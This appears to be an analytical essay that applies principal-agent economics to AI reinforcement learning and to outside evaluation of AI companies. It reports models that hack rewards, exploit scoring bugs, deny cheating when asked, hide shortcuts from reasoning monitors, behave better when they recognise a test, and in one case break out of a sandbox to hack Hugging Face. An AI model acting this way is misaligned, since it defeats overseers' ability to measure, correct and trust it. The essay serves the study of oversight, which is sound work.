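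If such an experiment used the odds from the website example, the models would predict that a selfish rater who pays the bonus approves no sites and an honest neutral rater approves 80%, provided the designer works and will never meet the payer again. A paying rater who approved some sites would show a sense of fairness that the models leave out. If a neutral rater approved more than 80%, that would show leniency, and the experiment could then measure whether the paying rater's fairness or the neutral rater's leniency costs the payer more.

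### Predictions with and without evidence

There is good evidence from Gujarat's auditors and the rating agencies that an assessor who depends on the agent's money will overrate him, and the loan data indicate that she overrates him more when he has more to lose. Company appraisals give many employees top grades, which suggests that supervisors can be lenient even when the people they rate don't pay them. There is less evidence that payment by the principal makes an assessor accurate, because clients with positions to protect can also want biased reports.

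The prediction that a principal who pays will call good work bad is much harder to observe in the field. Where it is true, agents will not rely on promises of a subjective bonus, so employers have no reason to make them. The full gap of 20.8 in the website example would appear as unsigned contracts rather than broken promises. Firms that do offer subjective bonuses, such as Lincoln Electric, have long relationships to protect, and the theory predicts that such employers will usually keep their word. A survey of existing bonuses might therefore find few cheated workers even if the theory is right.

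The sizes of most of the gaps also remain theoretical. None of these studies measures the waste from burning money, the savings from larger prize funds or the cost of letting a supervisor control the payroll. The cost-benefit estimate for Gujarat comes closest to valuing better assessment. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". The estimate also measures society's gain from the whole package, including the re-checks and the accuracy bonus, so it does not isolate the value of changing who pays the auditor.

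## Judging and rewarding in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems also have to judge work and reward it. Much of the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now consists of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and something scores each attempt. The training program uses the score as the reward, adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process does not require the model to want rewards or anything else.

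The score can come from human raters, who compare answers and pick the better one. Because people are slow, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. The reward model then scores far more answers than anyone could read. Developers can also use another language model to judge the answer, or run a program that checks the result.

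| Job | Website | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | The designer | The model in training |
| Observes and reports | The owner or a supervisor | Raters, a reward model, an AI judge or a test program |
| Sets the pay rule | The owner | The developer |
| Bears the cost of the reward | The owner | Nobody, apart from the cost of computing |

The practical test of whether judging and rewarding are separate is who keeps the money after a bad assessment. In AI training there is no money to keep, although the roles look combined because the developer runs both.

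Developers worry about reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score without doing what they wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by a group that tests AI models, described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code or interfered with a task's set-up. The same models disavowed such methods when asked. A year later, the British government's AI Security Institute tested five models on finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the models did not admit it when asked.

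### What carries over

The comparisons that follow are inferences from the assumptions of the economic models, not experimental findings.

The largest loss in the website example came from the owner's temptation to save 24 by calling a good site bad. An AI developer has no such temptation, because a high score costs no more than a low one and a false low score trains the model away from good work. The developer therefore doesn't need to burn money or set up a prize fund. The incentive gap of 20.8 disappears, and so does the designer's rent of 7.2, since nobody has to pay it. The temptation would return if a customer paid an AI company for each successful task, because the customer could save money by denying a success.

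Random errors also do less harm in AI training. When idleness passed for effort six times in ten, the owner could not afford the bonus and gave up, but a developer can run more attempts and pay for the extra computing. If careful work has a 0.8 chance of a good score, telling it from idleness takes about seven times as many attempts when idleness has a 0.6 chance as when it has a 0.3 chance.

Scoring errors that a model can repeat are much worse, and more attempts reinforce them. Suppose a developer trains a model to build websites and scores it by the visitor counter. Careful work gets a good score 80% of the time, while a script that generates fake visits always gets one. At first, 1% of attempts use the script. If each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its average score, the ratio of script use to careful work grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per round. The script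 is more common than careful work after 21 rounds and accounts for 99% of attempts after 42.

Telling the model what the developer wants may not prevent this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a non-profit that warns of dangers from AI, lists one such test. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, came to follow hints about the reward more than direct instructions.

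Judges can be lenient or biased in AI training too. Leniency that raises every score equally is harmless when raters only pick the better of two answers, just as a kind reviewer did no harm in a contest with fixed prizes. But a bias towards one kind of answer still affects which answer they pick. MIRI gives an example from OpenAI, where a reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than answers that did not. The models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit. A developer can limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, much as the chain of shops with a biased manager could cut the bonus, but the model then learns less from the scores that are right.

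Checking still takes a lot of work. AISI's staff read the records of test runs by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. Unlike the website owner, who could not bind herself to check half the time, a developer can rely on a training program to check a random sample exactly as instructed. The developer can also make up for rare checks with large penalties, which use no resources. If a shortcut adds 1 to the score and the program checks one attempt in a hundred, a penalty above 100 makes the shortcut unprofitable on average. But a system learns slowly from rare penalties. If it uses the shortcut in 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is checked.

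Secret tests like Rahman's work only if the agent cannot recognise them. During an impossible coding task, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, recorded a model's written reasoning about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and what they would catch. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability.

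An agent's work can influence its own assessment without a bribe, by persuading a rater, confusing an AI judge or changing the scoring program. The collusion-proofness principle doesn't help here because the developer has no bribe to match. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

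A mistaken reward may also do damage that the economic models leave out. Rewarding a shortcut changes the agent who will do the next job, whereas a bonus for a bad site costs the owner 24 once. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only* summarises studies of whether learned hacking spreads to other misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that it did, strongly and consistently, and that the misbehaviour included sabotage. When AISI repeated the experiment with openly available models, the models reliably learned to hack but only sometimes misbehaved more widely. Anthropic later paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026.

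### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a worker with several tasks will neglect the ones the employer cannot measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Wang and Huang apply this result to AI and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

They describe an answer by a list of qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. The model in training has a limited amount of effort, in practice computation, to divide among them, and it behaves as if it gave each quality a weight. For a quality that the evaluation covers, the weight is

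λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true importance)

For any other quality, only the second term counts. The number λ, called the alignment gap, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than what the developer really wants, drives behaviour.

Suppose a website's appearance and security matter equally, but the evaluation covers only appearance and weights it correctly. The model has 100 hours to divide between the two qualities, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so an even split would be best.

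| λ | Hours on appearance | Hours on security | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 0.001% |

Wang and Huang prove that some neglect remains whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses something, but not that the neglect is large. The last row would satisfy their theorem.

Wang and Huang's proof also assumes that the evaluation completely misses the same qualities every time. A single score that counted appearance and security in the right proportions would produce an even split of effort at any λ. They reject this solution, arguing that a single number can steer effort in only one direction. But in their model the developer's interest is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score equal to that sum would steer effort in the right direction. Random checks would also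 work. If the reward depended on appearance half the time and on security the other half, and the AI system could not tell which was being checked, both would matter equally on average. In practice nobody can list and check everything that matters, which is a good reason to expect reward hacking, but this is a limitation of evaluators and does not follow from having fewer scores than qualities.

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents that use tools, such as web browsers and databases. Every tool adds a quality to check, and so does every pair of tools that interact. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools create 19 qualities and 100 tools create 1,090. A developer who checks each tool only on its own covers 53% of the qualities with 10 tools and 9% with 100. They conclude from this that hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools are added.

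The conclusion that low coverage is dangerous also assumes that the whole reward rests on the few qualities the evaluation covers. With λ at 0.5, covering one of two equally important qualities wastes 5.1% of the value. Covering one of 100 wastes only 0.5% if its weight in the reward stays the same, because a single rewarded quality then draws little effort away from the other 99. If that quality instead carries as much weight as all 100 should have had together, the waste is 80%.

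The paper's more useful part is an index that compares the weight a quality gets with the weight it deserves. At a λ of 0.5, the index is 1 for appearance and 0.5 for security, so a developer could tell before release that security would suffer. If raters cannot tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the index predicts sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The index can only rank qualities that somebody has listed.

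Measured rates of hacking differ so much between models that developers evidently have some control over them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better judging may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists grading during reinforcement learning among the company's improvements, and in a simulation of internal coding tasks GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

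However, a model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative.

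### Keeping the monitor's evidence out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a second source of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested a monitor that read this reasoning during the training of an advanced model. The monitor detected reward hacking in coding tasks much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

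Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the model is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, can teach the model to hide shortcuts. The model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the shortcut also scores better than honest work, training reinforces the unmentioned shortcut, and the developer can no longer detect it from the model's reasoning.

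Google made this mistake by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

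If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported an improvement. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warned of the same mistake in judging corruption by the number of complaints.

The run was small and did not contribute to any finished product. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

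In this kind of separation, which does not depend on who bears the cost, the developer still judges and rewards but keeps one source of evidence out of the reward, much as Meyer and colleagues wanted managers to keep conversations about improvement apart from decisions on pay. The developer can still act on the evidence, for example by fixing a bug that the monitor reveals in a scoring program. Some pressure probably remains, because a developer who keeps changing the training until nothing triggers the monitor may end up selecting for models that avoid triggering it.

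A model's written reasoning can also become less reliable as evidence of what it is doing when nobody penalises the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, AISI's repetition of the Anthropic experiment, included some training runs with a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. In those runs, the model learned to hack while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the reward changed what the model did.

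### Stopping an action from affecting its own score

When an agent can interfere with its assessor, a better assessor may not be enough. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action an agent takes from the action it is scored on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently. It carries out one, and the assessor approves or disapproves of the other.

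To see why this helps, suppose the assessor approves of careful work 80% of the time and never approves of tampering. If the agent tampers, however, the assessor's approval registers whatever the agent does. Suppose also that the agent currently tampers one time in ten.

| Training method | Average score for careful work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Score the action carried out | 0.8 | 1 |
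| Score the other action | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Under the usual method, tampering earns the higher score, so the agent learns to do it more often. Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers one time in ten, which raises the scores of both actions and so favors neither. The other nine times, the score reflects the assessor's real opinion, so an action the assessor rates at 0.8 scores 0.82 on average (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1). Uesato and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds where agents could interfere with their own feedback. Agents trained in the standard way learned to tamper, while those trained with decoupled approval did the tasks without tampering.

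The method is weaker against interference that specifically favours tampering. If tampering made the assessor approve only of tampering, careful work would still score higher in the example (0.72 to 0.1), but an agent that already tampered more than about 44% of the time would learn to tamper even more.

A later method addresses agents that act several steps in advance to make an assessment easier to pass. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a model to write tests for a piece of software and then the software itself. With ordinary training, the model could raise its final score by writing easy tests. MONA rewards each step separately, based on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, because the software's score never affects the reward for the tests.

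Under MONA, the overseer has to recognise a good step before seeing its results, so the model may fail to learn strategies whose value only becomes clear later. The method protects the overseer from manipulation over several steps, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts within a single step, such as a well-written answer that fools the overseer.

### Models that judge their own work

Using one AI model to judge another is cheap, and the judge is often the same model as the agent or a closely related one. A second opinion of the website was valuable to the owner because it was independent of the first, and it would have added nothing if it had always repeated the first one's errors. An AI judge that misses the same things as the agent has this defect, even if it is impartial.

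An AI judge is often biased, because language models tend to favour their own output. Letina and colleagues suggested not telling reviewers who did which piece of work, but this may fail with an AI judge because it may recognise its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models could to some extent identify their own writing. The better a model was trained to do this, the more strongly it favoured that writing.

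Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly with good reason, but they were also more inclined to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the unjustified preference.

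A judge that generally favors the style of the model in training does little harm when every answer comes from that model, because all the scores rise equally. The bias matters when the judge compares a model with its rivals or with people, as in decisions about which model to release or whose work to use. Blind spots that the judge shares with the model are harmful in both situations, because the judge misses the same mistakes every time.

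### How far agency theory applies to AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that forecasts about AI should make more use of economists' decades of research on agency. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose influence over the future. Hanson read this as a claim that more capable agents would leave their principals worse off, and he found no support for that claim in the agency research.

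Principal-agent research has identified many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and easy coordination between agents. It has not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, other things being equal. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principals usually suffer only modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king who needs people to run his kingdom, and doubts that cleverer candidates would leave the king worse off. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, and thinks that anyone who predicts something much worse for AI has to explain why AI is different.

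Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the models are too brittle to support this conclusion. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result, so findings about sales staff may not apply to AI. They also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and, even after asking specialists, found only two. In principal-agent models, a rational agent normally faces an equally rational principal who knows every action the agent could take. Such models therefore cannot show whether a principal would overlook a dangerous action.

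In the website example, the bonus of 24 was right for a designer who could only work or be idle, and it left him 7.2 after the cost of his effort. Suppose he can also buy fake visits for 2, which guarantees a good signal. He then earns 24 − 2 = 22 by cheating, and a larger bonus would make cheating even more attractive. The owner calculated the bonus correctly for the actions he considered, but he left out cheating. In METR's examples of reward hacking, models similarly exploited bugs that the people who wrote the tests had missed.

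Hanson answered that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so the critics still have to show that AI differs in kind or degree. Carlier and Davidson do not think Christiano's scenario requires unusually large losses from each act of delegation. The danger he describes comes later, from what AI systems might do with the resources and influence they have gained, and agency models do not cover this later stage. Carlier and Davidson think new models could still help estimate how much AI agents might gain.

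Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some capability threshold an agent will put part of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. AISI also warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide it. Gray Swan's results show no sign of such a threshold so far, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models were among those that hacked least. But if models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, as Fable 5.2 seemed to, one would see results like these whether or not the models had passed the threshold.

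## Who pays the evaluators of AI companies

An AI company is also an agent. Its principal is the public, or a government acting for the public, because the public bears much of the risk if a system turns out to be dangerous. The company's effort is the care it takes to make its system safe, which outsiders can hardly see. Nobody pays the company a bonus for this care, but a good safety report helps it release the system, sell it and attract investors. Whoever writes the report therefore influences a large reward.

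Brundage (2026) and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. By late 2026, companies and governments had tried or proposed four main ways of assessing frontier AI, the most capable systems:

| Assessor | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls access | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
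| The company itself | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Evaluator invited by the company | The company | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | The company, or outsiders who read the report |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The company, unless a law requires access | Usually the company |
| Licensed private auditor (proposed) | Depends on the proposal | Depends on the proposal | The law | The government, which could block a release |

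Even where laws regulate AI, evaluation starts with companies assessing their own models. OpenAI wrote its frontier governance framework with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act in mind, but the framework describes how OpenAI assesses its own models. It covers models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases models it uses internally.

The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The rules require a conformity assessment, which checks that the system complies with the Act, but for most of the listed uses the provider does this assessment itself. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features need an outside assessor, whom the provider can normally choose.

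Government institutes choose what to test but have often relied on companies for access to models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that the American and British institutes and several private testers had examined early and final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI published their findings in its own reports "where possible and relevant".

### When the company marks its own work

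A company that assesses itself gains from a good report, so it is tempted to rate its work too highly, whereas the website owner was tempted to call good work bad.

Suppose that care costs the company 12 and releasing its system is worth 24. As in the website example, an honest test gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the company took care and 0.3 if it did not. If a bad result always stopped the release, care would gain the company 0.5 × 24 = 12, just enough to cover its cost. But if the company reports its own result and nobody checks, it can report a good result every time, so care gains it nothing.

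Burning money after a bad report kept the owner honest, but here it would give the company another reason to hide bad results. A penalty for false good reports would help instead. If accidents or leaks expose one false report in ten, the penalty must be at least 240 to offset a gain of 24. Damage to the company's reputation can be part of that penalty if customers find out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement does not show that anyone was dishonest, since judging whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves room for opinion, but a company has reasons to resolve the doubt in its own favour.

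### Access as a form of payment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks.

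Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun this work. It states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions deal with money, but an evaluator also needs access, which can influence it much as a fee can.

Suppose a year of access is worth 10 to an evaluator in research findings, reputation and donations, and the company normally renews the arrangement nine times in ten. At the start of each year, the arrangement is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal to six in ten, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30, three times the value of a year's access. The evaluator faces this loss even though no money changes hands and even if the company makes no threat. Tirole made the same point about auditors who hope to keep a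 client.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. In the economic models, such ties make evaluators more lenient even if they have nothing to lose.

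The terms of the arrangement came out a month after Gyges wrote, and they address some of the criticism. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it finds a removal justified.

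Anthropic had wider powers in the first large assessment, where it could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers advance faster.

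Even an honest company has reason to redact commercial secrets, so readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides something that makes the company look bad. METR's right to describe what is missing helps, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

### Conditions inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce reviews the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. The assignments are limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

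Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The company being assessed therefore has some control over the use of its employees' testimony.

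NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

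The approved list is a particular problem in light of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistle-blowing, in which a witness can speak safely only if the agent cannot tell who spoke. An employee whose approach to an assessor leads to a call to management does not have that anonymity. Access to the internal chat would provide some anonymity, because many people could have written or read the message that gave an assessor a lead.

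Future dealings can also influence an evaluator who takes no fee. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator who hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company. OpenAI at least recognises the problem, since its protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

### Licences, and who assigns the work

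Anthropic's legislative proposals have differed on how to deal with these problems. Its June 2026 framework, as described in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder), would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

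In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including outside testing and embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) quotes the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Companies would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".

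Compulsory access would weaken a company's hold over its evaluators, provided the company could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. A licence gives an evaluator something to lose if the government discovers a false report, but it may not be enough on its own. Gujarat's pollution board could already bar dishonest auditors, but false reports fell sharply only under a reform that combined random assignment, central payment and re-checks. The assignment system Anthropic proposed in June is the closest of its proposals to that reform, though a company that hires its evaluator would presumably still pay the fee.

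### Someone has to act on the report

An accurate report changes a company's behaviour only if it has consequences for the company. In the example, care was just worth its cost of 12 because a bad result always stopped the release. If officials act on only half of all bad results, care gains the company 0.5 × 0.5 × 24 = 6, so the company takes no care. Stopping systems that test well also weakens the incentive. If officials stop every system that tests badly and one in five that test well, care gains the company 0.4 × 24 = 9.6, which is still less than it costs.

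A government that had to prove a catastrophe was imminent before stopping a model would rarely stop a harmless one, but it would let many doubtful ones through. In November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, and even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also asked for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. In June he had already called for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

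Without such a power, evaluators depend on readers to act on their findings. METR stressed in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to audit anybody or to provide meaningful oversight. Still, NPR writes that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. The company can also act on findings itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it also lets a company present a serious failure as already dealt with.

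### Tests the developer cannot predict

Even an independent, government-backed evaluator can test only for dangers it knows about, and a company that knows the tests can prepare for them and neglect other dangers. Truong, Wang and colleagues study this problem as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator first announces how it will select and score tests. The developer then decides what to train its model to do well. Finally, the evaluator draws the tests and publishes the score. The developer cares only about the score, while the evaluator cares about everything that matters to society, including things it does not know how to test.

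For example, suppose ten dangers matter equally and the evaluator has tests for six. The developer has 100 hours to divide among the ten dangers, and its performance on each is the square root of the hours it spends there. If the evaluator publishes all six tests, the developer divides its time evenly among the six tested dangers, and its average performance across all ten is 2.45. An even split across all ten would give 3.16. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tests with gaps cannot guarantee the best outcome.

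Now suppose the evaluator draws one test at random and the developer thinks it could cover any of the ten dangers. If the developer knew which danger the test would cover, it could score 10 by spending all 100 hours on that one. Without knowing, it has a one in ten chance of picking the right danger, so the same approach scores 1 on average. Splitting the hours evenly scores 3.16, so the developer prepares for all ten dangers, including the four the evaluator cannot test.

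The method relies on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. A developer who learns which six tests exist will go back to preparing only for those six. Truong and colleagues show more generally that society loses little when the developer's beliefs about what is tested are close to what matters.

Repeated use gives the secret away. A single test also produces a noisy score, and the obvious remedy, using more tests each time, reveals more of them. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the loss after it has seen *m* tests is at most

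4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*)

where *N* is the number of possible tasks and *B* is the largest difference that any task can show between two models. No loss can exceed *B*, so this guarantee becomes worthless once *m* reaches a third of *N*. With 400 possible tasks, that happens after 134 tests:

| Tests per round | Noise in the score, compared with one test | Rounds until the guarantee is worthless |
|---|---|---|
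| 1 | 1 | 134 |
| 4 | about a half | 34 |
| 16 | about a quarter | 9 |

The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI systems to an existing test, from which they extracted eight skills. At first, the evaluator knew only about tasks that used four of them. The loss grew every round if the evaluator never changed its mix of tests, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tests. If the evaluator regularly looked for gaps and filled them, the loss rose at first and then fell.

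Evaluators can find gaps through users' complaints, incident reports and reviews of what their tests cover. But adding tests is slow: HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Truong and colleagues find that the worst policy is to reveal many tests and update them rarely, which is how many public benchmarks work. Secret tests are harder for the public to check, though, so it has to trust the evaluator more. An embedded evaluator who runs tests on the company's computers may also immediately reveal them to the company.

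### The case for leaving assessment to the company

The best argument for self-assessment is that the company knows more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need to work inside the company, but a company could reply that its own staff already do.

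Whether the knowledge of a company's staff outweighs their bias depends on how often the company hides what they find. Suppose outsiders miss 30% of dangerous faults and the company's staff miss only 10%. If the company conceals half of the faults its staff find, 55% of dangerous faults go unreported, compared with 30% when outsiders test. Self-assessment does better only if the company conceals less than about 22% of the faults its staff find.

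Outside evaluators can also create security risks, because they may need access to unreleased models and trade secrets that thieves could then steal from them. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, which would have been more serious if the key had given access to unreleased ones. Security rules can reduce this danger, but a company can also cite them as a convenient reason to restrict evaluators' access.

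Skilled evaluators are scarce as well. Anthropic lists expertise among its requirements because tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Many people with this expertise have worked at AI companies or have friends there, so a rule strict enough to exclude everyone with a reason to be lenient would also exclude some of the best evaluators. Even METR, which had deep access, and Anthropic's own researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's work.
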